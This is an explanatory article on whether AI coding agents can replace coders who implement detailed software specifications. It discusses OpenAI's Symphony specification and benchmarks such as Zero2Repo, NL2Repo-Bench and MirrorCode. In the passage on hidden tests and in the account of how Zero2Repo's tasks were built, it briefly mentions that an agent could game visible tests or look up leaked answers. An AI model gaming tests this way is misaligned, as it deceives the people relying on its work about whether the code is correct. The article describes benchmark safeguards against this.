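# Whether and when AI systems could replace coders who implement detailed software specifications

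## The coder's job and what it would mean to replace it

A software specification sets out what a program must do and leaves open how the code does it. A coder, in the narrow sense, turns a specification written by other people into working code. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and code and produce both on request, have been taking over parts of this work since 2021. By late 2026 the strongest of them could build some complete programs from a written specification without help. Whether and when they could do the coder's whole job depends a good deal on what counts as the job and what counts as replacement.

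The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, an entry in the government's handbook of occupations, comes close to describing the pure coder. Programmers turn designs by software developers and engineers into instructions a computer can follow, then test the code and fix mistakes. The companion entry, *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, describes developers as analysing what users need, designing each piece of a system and planning how the pieces will work together. Writing code is "not their primary responsibility". Software engineers take a wider view than developers and plan a project's scope and the order of the work.

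In practice, the two jobs overlap. The Bureau notes that programmers in some businesses do part of the designing, and that some developers write the code themselves instead of handing instructions to a programmer. The pure coder is therefore partly an abstraction, but a useful one, because it separates implementing a finished specification from producing it. An AI system could be very good at implementation and still be of little use to a company that does not yet know what it wants.

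### From one line of a specification to a working parser

A single requirement can show the steps. Suppose a company keeps its price list in a text file and wants a parser, a program that turns such a file into data other programs can use. The specification requires the parser to accept a caller's own converter for decimal numbers and leave whole numbers alone. This requirement is adapted from part of a larger task given to AI systems in *Zero2Repo* (2026), by Yang, Shi and colleagues. The caller is whatever program uses the parser. Its programmers may want their own converter because computers normally store fractions in binary, and 0.1 has no exact binary form. The stored value is slightly too large, from the eighteenth decimal place on. The error rarely matters in a video game, but accountants tend to want exact decimals.

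A coder who reads the line closely will find that it leaves three questions open. The first is whether the converter receives the characters as they stand in the file or a number that the parser has already made from them. If it receives a number, the rounding error is already there and the converter can't remove it. The second is whether the special values "infinity" and "not a number", which some file formats allow, count as decimals. The third is what should happen if the caller's converter returns a list, since the parser also produces lists when the file contains them and a careless implementation would mix the two up. In the full specification by Yang and colleagues, the converter gets the original characters, the special values go through it, and a converter that returns a list or a dictionary (a table of names and values) causes an error.

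For each gap, the coder must then either ask somebody or decide alone. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers*, from the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists consulting managers and engineers "to clarify program intent" among the job's tasks. Asking does not always settle the question. A developer writing in Stack Overflow's *The hardest part of building software is not coding, it's requirements* (2023) recalls noticing that users of an online shop could override the legally correct terms and conditions, which contradicted the signed requirements. He asked the client, a senior executive, whether to remove the option, and the executive said the situation would never arise. A few weeks before launch, the client's own tester reported it as a defect. In another case, the same developer asked how a health survey by text message should treat answers that matched none of the options,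 and after enough questions of this kind the team dropped the project. These are one developer's anecdotes, but they suggest that a replacement would need to notice which gaps matter, since asking about every gap would save little time and never asking would build its guesses into the product.

The next part of the job is the architecture, which is the division of the program into parts and the rules for how they pass data to each other. Even the small requirement about decimals constrains it. If one part of the parser turns every number into binary as soon as it reads it, and a later part applies the converter, the requirement can't be met without rebuilding both. The parser has to keep the original spelling until it knows what kind of number it has. In the Bureau's division of labour, much of this work belongs to the developer, and AI research has often made a similar assumption. Chen,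 Teng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Repo0* that most code-generating systems start from an existing architecture. Their own system first works out the boundaries between components and writes code only once those have stopped changing. A coder has more to work out when the specification leaves the architecture open than when it includes diagrams.

This requirement takes only a few lines of code. If the characters spell a whole number, the code produces that number; otherwise, it passes the characters to the converter and checks the result. The coder then builds the program, which means fetching the libraries it depends on, translating the source code into a form the machine can run (in languages that need this), and packaging the result so that others can install it. Beginners are often surprised at how much time this takes.

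Testing against the specification would mean at least checking that the parser returns exactly 0.1 when given 0.1 and an exact-decimal converter, checking that it returns an ordinary whole number when given 1, and trying a converter that misbehaves. But a coder's tests tend to share the coder's misunderstandings. Someone who assumed that the converter receives a finished number will build the same assumption into the test, and the test will pass.

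After that the parser has to work inside the programs that call it. Yang and colleagues' specification requires the error for a misbehaving converter to differ from the error for a malformed file. A parser that uses the same error for both can look good on its own, but the calling program will show a shopkeeper a message that the price list is broken when the fault is in the accounting code.

Finally, the specification changes. Suppose that a year later the accountants notice that the parser returns a price written as 5 as a plain whole number but 5.00 as an exact decimal, and they want both to be exact decimals. That reverses half of the original line. The coder must find every place that relied on the old rule and make the change without breaking the programs of other customers who still rely on it. Brooks (1987) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that all successful software gets changed, because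 people who like a program try it on cases it was not made for, and because a useful program outlives the machines it first ran on. A system that can write a correct parser but cannot safely change it later can do only the first part of the coder's job.

### Three meanings of "replace"

"AI can replace coders" may be a claim about ability, meaning that a system given the specification can deliver a program that meets it without a person doing any of the steps above. Tests of AI systems measure something like this ability, usually for some of the steps and seldom for the last.

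The claim that an AI system can replace a coder may also mean that the system does the work for less money than a person would, at equal reliability. That cost includes checking the code as well as running the model. In an invented example, each attempt by an AI system costs $5 and succeeds half the time, and a programmer needs two hours to find out whether an attempt succeeded. At the Bureau's median programmer pay for 2024, $47.44 an hour, each attempt comes to about $100 and each accepted program to about $200. A coder whom the company trusts to do the same job in four hours, with no further check, costs about $190. If automatic tests that catch every failure replaced the two hours of checking, the cost with the same model would fall to $10 per accepted program. The example leaves out overheads and the damage from undetected errors, but it shows why the comparison depends so much on who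 or what can tell good code from bad, and at what cost.

An AI system could be as reliable as a human coder and still make errors. Parnas (1985), a computer scientist who spent years trying to make military software more dependable, described programming as a craft of trial and error, in which companies release a program once they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management. That was the standard for human programmers in 1985, and may still be. An AI system that made the same number of errors could still be worse to use if its errors were harder to find or caused more expensive failures.

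The third claim is that employers stop hiring people to do this job. Cheap and capable AI systems make that more likely but don't guarantee it. Northeastern University's *Lecture 38*, from a programming course, describes the effect of COBOL, a business programming language of the late 1950s. COBOL made programs much easier to write than the machine-specific languages before it, which led to more programmers and more uses for programs. Demand can grow faster than the labour per program shrinks, though one precedent doesn't prove that it will again. Hiring can also fall without AI systems taking over all the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects some of the programmers' more skilled tasks to move to software developers, so the job title could decline while people still do much of the work under another one. And a company that expects good AI systems in two years may stop hiring juniors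 today.

### The terms, and five questions for each case

Most of the evidence since 2025 concerns coding agents rather than models that answer a single request. A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, writes code, runs commands and reads the output until it judges the task finished. Given the line about decimals, an agent might write the parser, run it on 0.1, find digits in the output that indicate binary rounding, trace them to a conversion made too early, and rewrite that part.

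The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Harnesses differ in how long they let the agent run, whether they remind it to test its work, and how well they help it keep track of what it has read. The same model can therefore score differently in different harnesses, so a result reported with only the model's name is incomplete.

Hidden tests are acceptance tests that the agent never sees while it works. An agent that could read a test for the input 0.1 could write a parser that handles 0.1 and no other decimal. Hiding the tests makes that kind of cheating much harder, but a program that passes them all can still mishandle cases nobody thought to test.

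A reference implementation is an existing program whose behaviour is treated as correct and used to check new code. If a good parser already exists, testers can run it on thousands of files and require the new parser to produce the same output. They can also run their own tests on the existing parser to make sure that a correct program would pass. Most coders writing something new have no reference implementation, so a test built on one is in that respect easier than the job.

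Demonstrations of AI coding differ so much in these respects that their headline numbers are hard to compare directly. Five questions help:

1. What form did the specification take? A page of requirements, a thousand-page standard and a finished program to copy leave very different amounts for the coder to decide.
2. Who supplied the tests? An agent that receives a thorough test suite has been spared some of the hardest work, and somebody had to write that suite.
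3. How large was the program? A parser of a few thousand lines has far fewer parts that can interfere with each other than an operating system.
4. What did people still do? They may have chosen the architecture, restarted agents that got stuck, or reviewed every change, and any of these belongs in the cost.
5. What remained wrong when the work stopped? A pass rate of 99% can mean a misspelt error message or prices that are silently off.

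### Earlier attempts

People have hoped for a machine that writes programs from specifications for almost as long as computers have existed. The results in the next few paragraphs are historical and are not evidence about present systems. In the 1980s this was called "automatic programming". Higher Order Software, an American vendor, promised in undated publicity that its product USE.IT would check specifications for logical errors and then write the source code automatically.

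Parnas was unimpressed, arguing that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for using a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. A higher-level language is one further from the machine's own instructions. In the 1940s, the term meant that a programmer wrote a short code and the machine punched the corresponding holes in the paper tape. Later it meant translating languages such as FORTRAN. He argued that writing a specification that describes an algorithm is already programming, and that a program produced from one that doesn't is usually far too slow. He added that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs, which is true whatever the technology.

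Brooks divided the difficulty of software into essence, which is working out a program's interlocking concepts, and accidents, which come from expressing those concepts in code. Removing all the accidents would make the work ten times faster only if they had been nine-tenths of it, and he doubted that they were. His argument is about software development as a whole, whereas a coder receives part of the essence already worked out in the specification. It is therefore a weaker argument against replacing coders than against a tenfold speedup in software development.

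In 2019, *A Partial Survey on AI Technologies Applicable to Automated Source Code Generation*, written for the US Army by Loaiza, Wheeler and Birdwell, reported that automated code generation was still an unsolved problem and that many methods worked only in laboratories or on small problems. The current line of systems began in 2021 with Codex, OpenAI's language model for code, which OpenAI tested on short, self-contained programs. (OpenAI has since reused the name for a harness.) The Northeastern University lecture explains that such models differ from the automatic programming of the 1980s because their input is ordinary text, which contains no algorithm and lacks the precise meaning of a programming language. The lecture also held that humans still had to do the overall design of software because models could produce only a limited amount of code at a time, a limit that coding agents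 have since greatly raised. Its other concern, that nothing guarantees a vague request will produce the code somebody wanted, is harder to dismiss.

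## How detailed a specification has to be: OpenAI's Symphony

One way to keep a coding agent from guessing is to give it a more detailed request. By March 2026 OpenAI had taken this approach quite far with Symphony, a program it published mainly as a specification for other people's coding agents to implement. One critic replied that the specification was so detailed that it was nearly a program already. If good specifications generally end up that detailed, replacing coders saves less than it seems to, because whoever writes the specification has to do most of the coder's thinking.

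Symphony assigns work to coding agents. Many software companies list their tasks in an issue tracker, where each task has a ticket with a description and a state such as "In Progress". Symphony checks a tracker called Linear every 30 seconds, creates a folder for each open ticket and starts a Codex agent there. By default, it runs up to ten agents at once. If an agent crashes or stalls, Symphony restarts it. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, explain that most people at OpenAI could comfortably supervise only three to five agent sessions at a time. With Symphony, employees review finished work instead of steering each session.

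### A specification written for agents

OpenAI's *Symphony Service Specification* is 2,169 lines long, or roughly 80,000 characters. It covers the data Symphony keeps, the format of its settings, the conditions for starting and stopping an agent, and the response to each kind of failure. Much of it is ordinary technical English, and it deliberately leaves some choices to implementers, such as whether agents need a person's approval before they run commands.

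Other passages are exact to the millisecond. After a failed run, Symphony waits before it tries again, for a time given by this formula:

delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum)

The delay is in milliseconds, "attempt" counts the retries from 1, and "min" means the smaller of the two values. The default maximum is 300,000, or five minutes. For the first retry, the power of two is 1, so the delay is 10 seconds. The next four delays are 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds. The sixth would be 320 seconds, which exceeds the maximum, so Symphony waits 300 seconds for that retry and every later one.

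A coder who turns this line into Python has to change little more than the symbols for multiplication and powers. If OpenAI had written "wait longer after each failure, up to five minutes", the coder would have had to choose the first delay and the rate of growth. Even the formula needs the definitions around it, because programmers often count from 0, which here would wrongly give a first delay of 5 seconds.

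The specification also leaves a gap when a retry comes due while all the agent slots are busy. The prose rules put the ticket back in the queue but give no waiting time, so a coder might reasonably try again every second. Pseudocode near the end of the document, which is laid out like a program but written for people to read, raises the attempt number by one and records an error. This suggests that the delay doubles even though nothing has failed, so a ticket could wait five minutes for a slot that comes free in five seconds. It isn't clear whether OpenAI wanted that, but in this case the coder has to read the pseudocode to learn what the prose means.

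OpenAI also listed all the main settings a second time, in a section it called "intentionally redundant", so that an agent could write that part of the program quickly. The blogger ezyang (2010) had warned that two authoritative versions of a specification are hard to keep up to date and can conflict. In the edition that OpenAI included in its April 2026 announcement, the repeated list contained a limit of 20 turns per agent session, which the main definition of the agent settings omitted. Another passage let implementers pass an agent's question on to a person, while a later one required the run to fail at once. OpenAI fixed both inconsistencies in a later edition.

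The document ends with a long list of behaviours to test, but the implementer has to write the tests, so if they misread the specification, the same mistake can appear in both the code and the tests.

### What agents built from the document

According to Kotliarskyi and colleagues, Codex built the first version from the specification "in one shot", using Elixir, a language well suited to supervising many processes at once. The team then kept revising both the program and the specification. They also had Codex implement the specification in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, and used the results to find ambiguities in it. They report that Codex succeeded in every language, but don't say what counted as success or how much correction each version needed.

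OpenAI's engineers extracted the specification from Symphony after they had built two versions of the program and teams across the company had begun to use it. The first version was rough and unreliable. They built the second inside their own project's code repository, which they had set up with agents in mind. Much of the specification's detail presumably comes from watching these versions run, so a fair estimate of the effort needed to write it would include at least part of the effort of building them.

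On the front page of its *Symphony* repository, OpenAI suggests that readers tell their favourite coding agent to build the program in a language of their choice. Gabriella Gonzalez, a programmer, did so and described the result in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all. She gave the specification to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked for a version in Haskell. The program had several bugs, which she had Claude fix. It then ran without error messages but still didn't work. Her test ticket asked for an empty Git repository, which is a folder with a change history and takes one command to create. The Codex agent that the program had started kept running silently and made no progress.

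This was one attempt with one agent, and Gonzalez doesn't establish whether the specification, Claude's code or the connection to Codex was at fault. She expects the objection that a more common language would have worked better, and answers that an agent that struggles with Haskell isn't generalising beyond its training data. She may be right, but that would be a weakness of the agent rather than the specification.

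One of OpenAI's later changes to the specification may help explain Gonzalez's trouble. The April edition included sample messages for starting a Codex session, with a warning that the exact field names might vary. The later edition drops the samples, sends implementers to Codex's own documentation, and gives that documentation priority if the two conflict. A description of another program's interface easily goes out of date, and the change suggests that the samples had caused trouble, though there is no evidence that they caused Gonzalez's.

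Other people have built on the document too. Trilogy AI's *From Spec-Driven Work to Work Orchestration* announces OpenSymphony, a Rust program that follows OpenAI's design but runs its agents in a different harness, OpenHands. The plan for *symphony-cli 0.1.0*, also in Rust, follows the specification section by section. At that stage 25 tests passed, but the connection to Linear was still a placeholder. *Symphony Go* lists most of the core behaviour as finished, although its account name suggests that it belongs to an OpenAI employee. The document is evidently good enough to start from, but we don't know how much of the work people did in these projects, so they are weak evidence that an agent can implement the specification alone.

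OpenAI doesn't present its own version as a finished product either. In a notice quoted in *Symphony*, Lossless Group's profile of the project, OpenAI calls the Elixir code a prototype for evaluation only and recommends that users build a hardened version from the specification.

### The argument that a detailed specification is code

Gonzalez uses Symphony to argue against the whole idea of generating programs from specifications. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

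1. A company can rely on an agent to build the right program only if the specification settles every choice that matters.
2. A text that settles all of those choices must be about as precise as code, and will end up looking like code.
3. Precision is what makes programming laborious, so writing such a text costs about as much as writing the program.
4. Replacing the coder therefore saves little, since most of the work has moved to the person who writes the specification.

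To support the second step, she points to the retry formula, the long lists of data fields and the pseudocode. She also quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who doubted that talking to machines in everyday language would make people's lives simpler. He thought mathematics advanced when it replaced words with symbols.

The third step is harder to support. Gonzalez estimated that the specification was one-sixth the size of the Elixir program, which would put that program at around 13,000 lines. The specification could have taken more than a sixth as much work as the code, because a single line about when to delete files can take an afternoon's discussion. But the same text served for at least six languages, and nobody had to repeat that discussion for each one.

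The argument is also about the total cost of making software, whereas the coder in the narrow sense starts with a specification that somebody has already paid for. The case for replacing that coder depends on how much more detail an agent needs than a person would. Suppose a coder needs ten days to implement an ordinary specification. If using an agent adds three days of work for the specification's writer and two days of checking, the company saves five days of labour, less the cost of running the agent. If it adds eight days for the writer and two of checking, the company saves nothing. For Gonzalez's conclusion to hold, the extra detail and checking must take nearly as much labour as the coder's whole job. We can't tell from Symphony whether they do, because nobody has published how long its specification took to write.

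Gonzalez's second example is YAML, the text format Symphony uses for its settings. YAML has an extremely detailed specification and a suite of conformance tests, yet most programs that read it don't fully conform. This is good reason to doubt that more detail guarantees a correct program. But people wrote most of those programs, so the example counts against human coders about as much as against agents.

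An older form of the objection came up in an online discussion in 2010. The argument was that a client who could state a request formally could also write the code. On this view, the real test of AI was whether it could talk to a client who had only a rough idea, work out what the client wanted and build it, rather than turn a formal specification into a program.

The claim about clients is not true in general. Anyone can specify sorting completely by asking for a list of the same names in alphabetical order, but writing a program that sorts a billion names quickly takes some training. The claim is much closer to the truth for a payroll system, where the rules about overtime and holidays make up most of the program. Brooks makes a similar distinction between working out a program's concepts and expressing them in code. Even a client who could write the code may have more valuable uses for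 their time. The second half of the objection is about deciding what to build, which is outside the coder's narrow job.

### What the agent can fill in

The usual reply to Gonzalez is that a specification doesn't need to settle everything, because a competent implementer fills in the rest. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* makes this reply more precise. For every specification there is a set of programs that satisfy it, and adding detail makes the set smaller. A specification is sufficient once its writer would be content with any program left in the set, within reason. The set may still contain thousands of programs, so the specification is not itself one of them.

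By this standard, OpenAI could probably have left out the retry formula. A program that waited 8 seconds after the first failure, or tripled the delay each time, would suit nearly everyone, and language models have been trained on many programs that retry this way. So although the formula is the line that looks most like code, it is poor evidence that a specification has to be written like code.

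*Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* gives a more familiar example: SQL, a language for asking questions of databases. A query describes the answer the user wants and lets the database choose the order of the results, so it can work faster. Most programmers would still call a query code, and it can be so short only because other people spent decades building the database software that runs it.

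The reply is less convincing when several choices look sensible but the client would accept only one. For example, when a ticket reaches a final state such as "Done", Symphony stops the agent and deletes the folder it was working in. When a ticket moves to a state that is neither active nor final, such as "Human Review" under the default settings, Symphony stops the agent but keeps the folder. Suppose the specification had required only that Symphony stop work and clean up once a ticket is no longer active. Deleting the folder in both cases would be a natural reading, and the program would pass a test that checked for leftover files. But any work the agent had not saved elsewhere would be lost just when someone needed to review it.

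Other choices are arbitrary but have to be the same across several programs. *Spec driven development doesn't work if you're too confused* gives the names of data fields and the format of messages between programs as examples. Nothing about the task determines whether a field should be "issue_id" or "ticketNumber", so two agents with the same loose specification will build programs that can't exchange data. This justifies Symphony's long lists of fields better than it justifies its retry formula. A dashboard that reads Symphony's output needs the exact names, and even a very skilled agent couldn't guess them.

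OpenAI's engineers had the same problem with Symphony. Once they stopped steering agents during the work, Kotliarskyi and colleagues write, the agents sometimes produced something that "completely missed the mark". The engineers then improved the documentation and added more automatic checks, and they still work directly with an agent on ambiguous problems. They also found that wrong guesses did little harm when the task was only to explore an idea, because they could throw the result away, which a company can't do with software that runs its payroll.

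Deciding how much to specify is hard because nobody knows in advance which omissions will matter. O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* argues that the total work is lowest somewhere between no specification and a complete one, with some structure, examples of what the client means and automatic checks. The reprint in Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) argues that very short requests only postpone the work, because someone must then review the output, explain what the request meant, run the tests again and find the next gap. This seems right, although it is based on experience rather than measurement.

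Agents could also help to find the gaps. *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of slides from UT Austin, recommends that the agent list the choices it faces before it writes code, and that people approve any that would affect other programs. The client would then answer a few questions instead of writing 2,000 lines, much as clients do with a human coder. This works only if the agent recognises that it is making a choice. In the folder example, an agent that took "clean up" to mean "delete" would probably not have asked.

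## Building programs from a requirements document: Zero2Repo

Yang and colleagues designed Zero2Repo to measure what an agent can do with a specification on its own, a question the Symphony projects left open. Zero2Repo, the source of the earlier example about decimal numbers, is the published experiment closest to the coder's job. An agent gets a written specification and an empty folder, and must deliver a complete repository, meaning the source code, settings and any built files the program needs to run. Hidden tests then determine whether the program is accepted. In October 2026 the best system succeeded on 15 of 17 tasks.

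### From an empty folder to a verdict

Each task comes with two documents. The requirements document describes each feature's normal use, boundary cases and failures. The interface contract specifies everything other programs will rely on, such as the names of functions and commands, the values they return and the errors they raise. This includes arbitrary choices, such as the names of Symphony's data fields. The agent chooses the architecture, the algorithms and how to divide the code into files.

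These documents are more helpful than most specifications, which rarely describe the mistakes a coder is likely to make. The requirements document lists ways to get the decimal converter wrong, such as ignoring it or applying it to whole numbers too.

The agent works alone for up to two hours in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and software. The programming language and necessary libraries are already installed. The agent can run any number of commands, and its instructions encourage it to write tests and keep fixing what fails. It can't reach GitHub or similar sites, and the package installer blocks downloads of the original program the task is based on. To submit, the agent writes a one-line file with a prescribed text. If it stops without doing so, it fails regardless of the quality of its code.

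A script then copies the agent's folder into a fresh container with no network access, adds the hidden tests and runs them. The script installs and builds nothing, so a program that depends on something elsewhere in the agent's old container will fail. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. No person or language model judges the code, and the agent never learns which tests it failed.

### How the tasks were made

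Yang and colleagues took existing open-source projects and used a single version of each. Language models wrote the two documents and the hidden tests from each project's code, documentation and tests. The models also replaced names that would identify the project. For example, Click, a widely used library for building command-line programs, became "Optlyn".

A test suite can reject a correct program or accept a wrong one. Yang and colleagues checked for the first error by adapting the original program to the new names and requiring it to pass every test. They checked for the second by taking a program that had passed and breaking it, replacing it with an empty one, or adding a forbidden shortcut, then confirming that the tests rejected each version. These checks showed that one suite accepted a program that ignored a ban on input and output, and that another never enforced a rule about status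 codes. In one task, the installed tools included the original program, so an agent could have looked up the right answers. The first 11 tasks needed between one and four rounds of checking.

In each round, a strong coding agent also worked through the task, and a review checked that the specification stated everything the tests required. This removed many ambiguities before the 18 systems in the experiment received the specifications. As with Symphony, the program was written before its specification, so the original programmers had already found and settled the awkward cases. A coder in a company more often gets a document that nobody has tried to implement. This is probably the biggest difference between Zero2Repo and the real job, and it makes Zero2Repo easier.

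Nine of the 17 programs are in Python, and the other eight are in TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig. The programs range from a one-time password generator, with 80 hidden tests, to a memory store for AI agents, with 585. Yang and colleagues give no line counts, but most of the programs are single-purpose libraries or command-line tools.

### Results

The experiment covered 18 model-harness pairs, with one run per task. Codex is OpenAI's harness and Claude Code is Anthropic's, while OpenCode works with models from many companies. The table shows the four models that ran in two harnesses, and one much cheaper model.

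| Model | Harness | Tasks solved (of 17) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 | $80.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 12 | $80.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 | $195.69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 | $178.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 10 | $58.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | OpenCode | 9 | $71.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 9 | $16.48 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenCode | 6 | $15.06 |
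| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 7 | $3.36 |

With Codex, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 15 minutes per task and cost an average of $4.74. At the median programmer's pay of $47.44 an hour, $4.74 would buy six minutes of a person's work. But Yang and colleagues spent one to two hours inspecting each task before release, which at the same rate would cost $47 to $95, or ten to twenty times as much as the agent. An employer who doesn't already have a specification and tests of this quality would have to pay for similar work.

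Of the 306 runs, 134 passed. Another 121 received a complete verdict and failed at least one test. The remaining 51 got no complete verdict: 28 ran out of time, 19 ended without a submission, three hit a limit on how much text the model could produce while reasoning, and one had its tests interrupted. All 136 runs that used models from OpenAI or Anthropic received a complete verdict.

That is a recent achievement. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long et al., 2025), a similar test for Python programs, found that GPT-5 did not declare its work finished in 84.5% of tasks. Often it had set up part of the program and then stopped to ask whether to continue, with nobody there to answer.

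### Two failed tests out of 507

Of the 121 judged failures, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, and 23 of those passed at least 99%. If passing 90% were enough for acceptance, 229 of the 306 runs would have succeeded, or 75% instead of 44%.

The third task was to build a TypeScript library that reads and writes YAML, the format of Symphony's settings. GPT-6 Astra with Codex got no credit because its library passed only 505 of the 507 tests. Claude Opus 5.5 also passed 505 in both of its harnesses. Three of the 18 model-harness pairs passed all 507, including GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode, so the specification was clear enough to build the library from.

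All-or-nothing acceptance is severe when a program has this many tests. Suppose that an agent has a 99.6% chance of passing each test (505 out of 507), and that the tests are independent of one another. Its chance of passing all of them is then

(505/507)^507 ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. To pass the whole suite half the time, it would need a 99.86% chance on each test. Real tests aren't independent, because one misunderstood rule can fail several at once, and this makes a perfect score more likely than the formula suggests. Still, a system can be very reliable on each requirement and fail most large tasks.

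Yang and colleagues haven't published which tests each run failed, so it is unclear how much the two failures would matter to a user. They might concern an error message of the wrong type, or they might concern quotation marks. A YAML library that saves the product code "0123" has to keep the quotation marks, because otherwise the next program may read the code as a number and drop the zero. A library that omitted them in one unusual layout could fail only two tests and still corrupt a company's product list without anybody noticing.

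Nobody has tested whether a human coder's first delivery would pass these tasks. For the larger programs, one written within two hours almost certainly would not. With a week or two, a good coder might well pass, but it would be surprising if most did so on every task. Gonzalez pointed out that most existing YAML programs don't fully conform to the format's specification. A score of 505 out of 507 is probably good by the standard of ordinary first deliveries.

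However, Zero2Repo is stricter than most workplaces, where a coder can usually fix the failures a tester reports. The agent gets no chance to fix its code after testing. Ding and colleagues have some evidence on how much feedback helps. When they showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 all the tests in advance, it fully passed 18 of 104 tasks instead of 3, and its average pass rate rose from 40.2% to 59.4%. That model, now a year old, still failed most tasks.

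If a company has a thorough acceptance suite and the agent can repair the program, one that fails two tests may therefore be worth nearly as much as one that fails none. A company without such a suite would have to rely on the agent's own tests and wouldn't know that anything was wrong.

Not every failure was a near miss. No system solved the fourteenth task, a C navigation filter that estimates a moving object's position from imperfect measurements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 with OpenCode came closest, passing 316 of 320 tests, but GPT-6 Sol with Codex passed only 151, and five systems submitted a program late or not at all.

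### How much the harness matters

GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks with Codex and 12 with OpenCode, but this is weak evidence that Codex is the better harness for this model. The two sets of runs differed on five tasks, of which Astra solved four only with Codex and one only with OpenCode. Five coin tosses would split at least this unevenly three times in eight, so the difference could easily be luck. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, solved three more tasks with OpenCode than with Anthropic's own Claude Code.

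Other experiments disagree about the size of the effect. Ding and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three harnesses and found average pass rates within about one percentage point of each other. Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a much larger range in *RepoGenesis*, a test in which agents build small web services. On the Python tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully passed 2% in a harness called DeepCode and 24% in GitHub's Copilot, although the commercial products may not have run the same version of the model. A poor harness can evidently greatly lower a good model's pass rate. Repeated runs would be needed to tell whether one good harness is better than another or just luckier, and Yang and colleagues have published only one run per task.

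### How far the results can be trusted

The headline figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 17 programs. Even if they were a random sample of similar software, 15 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 66% to 97%. The eight non-Python programs are too few to compare languages.

The sample is also not random. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose the first 11 tasks from well-known projects whose code the models had probably seen in training, so part of the success may come from memory. Across all 18 pairs, 51% of the runs on those 11 tasks passed, compared with 31% on the other six. But the six may be harder, and GPT-6 Astra with Codex did about equally well on both groups, solving ten of 11 and five of six.

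Zero2Repo leaves out some of a coder's work. The agent cannot ask anyone about gaps in the specification, and the requirements never change after delivery. No score depends on whether another programmer could understand the code, so a program could pass every test and still be very hard to maintain.

### When the starting material is different

NL2Repo-Bench leaves the agent less architecture to work out than Zero2Repo does. Its documents average 18,800 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), describe each function and class, and include the folder layout. Yet when Ding and colleagues published the benchmark in December 2025, no system fully passed more than five of the 104 tasks.

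Newer models have improved on this, though by less than Zero2Repo might suggest. In single runs reported in *E2E-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5 fully passed 22.1% of the NL2Repo-Bench tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.7%. The best systems in Zero2Repo use later models, which explains some of the gap but perhaps not all of it. Program size is unlikely to explain the gap, because every model solved a greater share of the tasks in *E2E-SWE*'s own benchmark, which has larger programs.

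The tests are a more plausible reason. Ding and colleagues used each project's original test suite, written by people who knew the code and could rely on details that an outsider wouldn't guess. They tried to document everything the tests used, but mismatched function signatures and class attributes remained a common cause of failure. Yang and colleagues rewrote the tests so that they depended only on the published interface. If this explains much of the difference, some failures on NL2Repo-Bench happened because the document left out details, which human coders also encounter but can usually ask about.

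The scoring method affects results as much as the tests do. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 75.3 on NL2Repo-Bench, presumably the usual average pass rate, which sounds far better than fully passing 22.1% of the tasks. A problem during testing can change a score even more. In one run described in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 officially scored zero because one test stopped the whole test run. When the researchers ran each test file separately, the same program scored 78.5%.

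RepoGenesis gives the agent less to work from. It provides a list of libraries and a README file that describes the service and the requests it must answer. The agent must also supply a script that starts the service. Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result. On the Python tasks, 95% of its services started, but only 24% passed every test, even though the suites averaged only 27 tests per program. Across all the systems, about half of the serious faults that Peng and colleagues classified were inconsistencies between a program's own files. These results come from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra would do with the same README. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their READMEs are idealised, since real requirements may be ambiguous or incomplete, or arrive in pieces.

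## Rebuilding programs from their behaviour: MirrorCode and ProgramBench

A coder who is replacing an old program can run it to fill the gaps in its documentation. Two benchmarks from the first half of 2026, MirrorCode and ProgramBench, test whether AI agents can do the same. In both, the agent gets a working program and its documentation but not the source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Claude Opus 4.7, then one of the strongest coding models, fully rebuilt 56% of MirrorCode's programs on average, but none of ProgramBench's 200. Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the benchmarks, especially in whether the agent could check its work against real tests.

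### An existing program as the specification

One of MirrorCode's programs, gotree, is a toolkit for biologists who work with phylogenetic trees, the family trees of species. Biologists often write such a tree as a line of text:

((human:1,chimp:1):2,gorilla:3)

The numbers are the lengths of the branches. Suppose that a command removes the chimpanzee. The human branch of length 1 then merges with the branch of length 2 above it, and the result is

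(human:3,gorilla:3)

The documentation might explain all this without specifying whether the program prints the length as 3, 3.0 or 3.000000. An agent can find out by running the original on this tree. It can also test what happens when a user tries to remove a species that isn't in the tree.

The requirement about decimal numbers left three questions open, and a coder could have settled them all in a few seconds by running a reference implementation. The agent still has to think of the questions. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, compare running the program to a developer asking a product manager what the output should be for a given input. The comparison is a little generous, since a product manager can also explain what a feature is for or admit that a rule was a mistake. A perfect copy of a program's behaviour includes its bugs.

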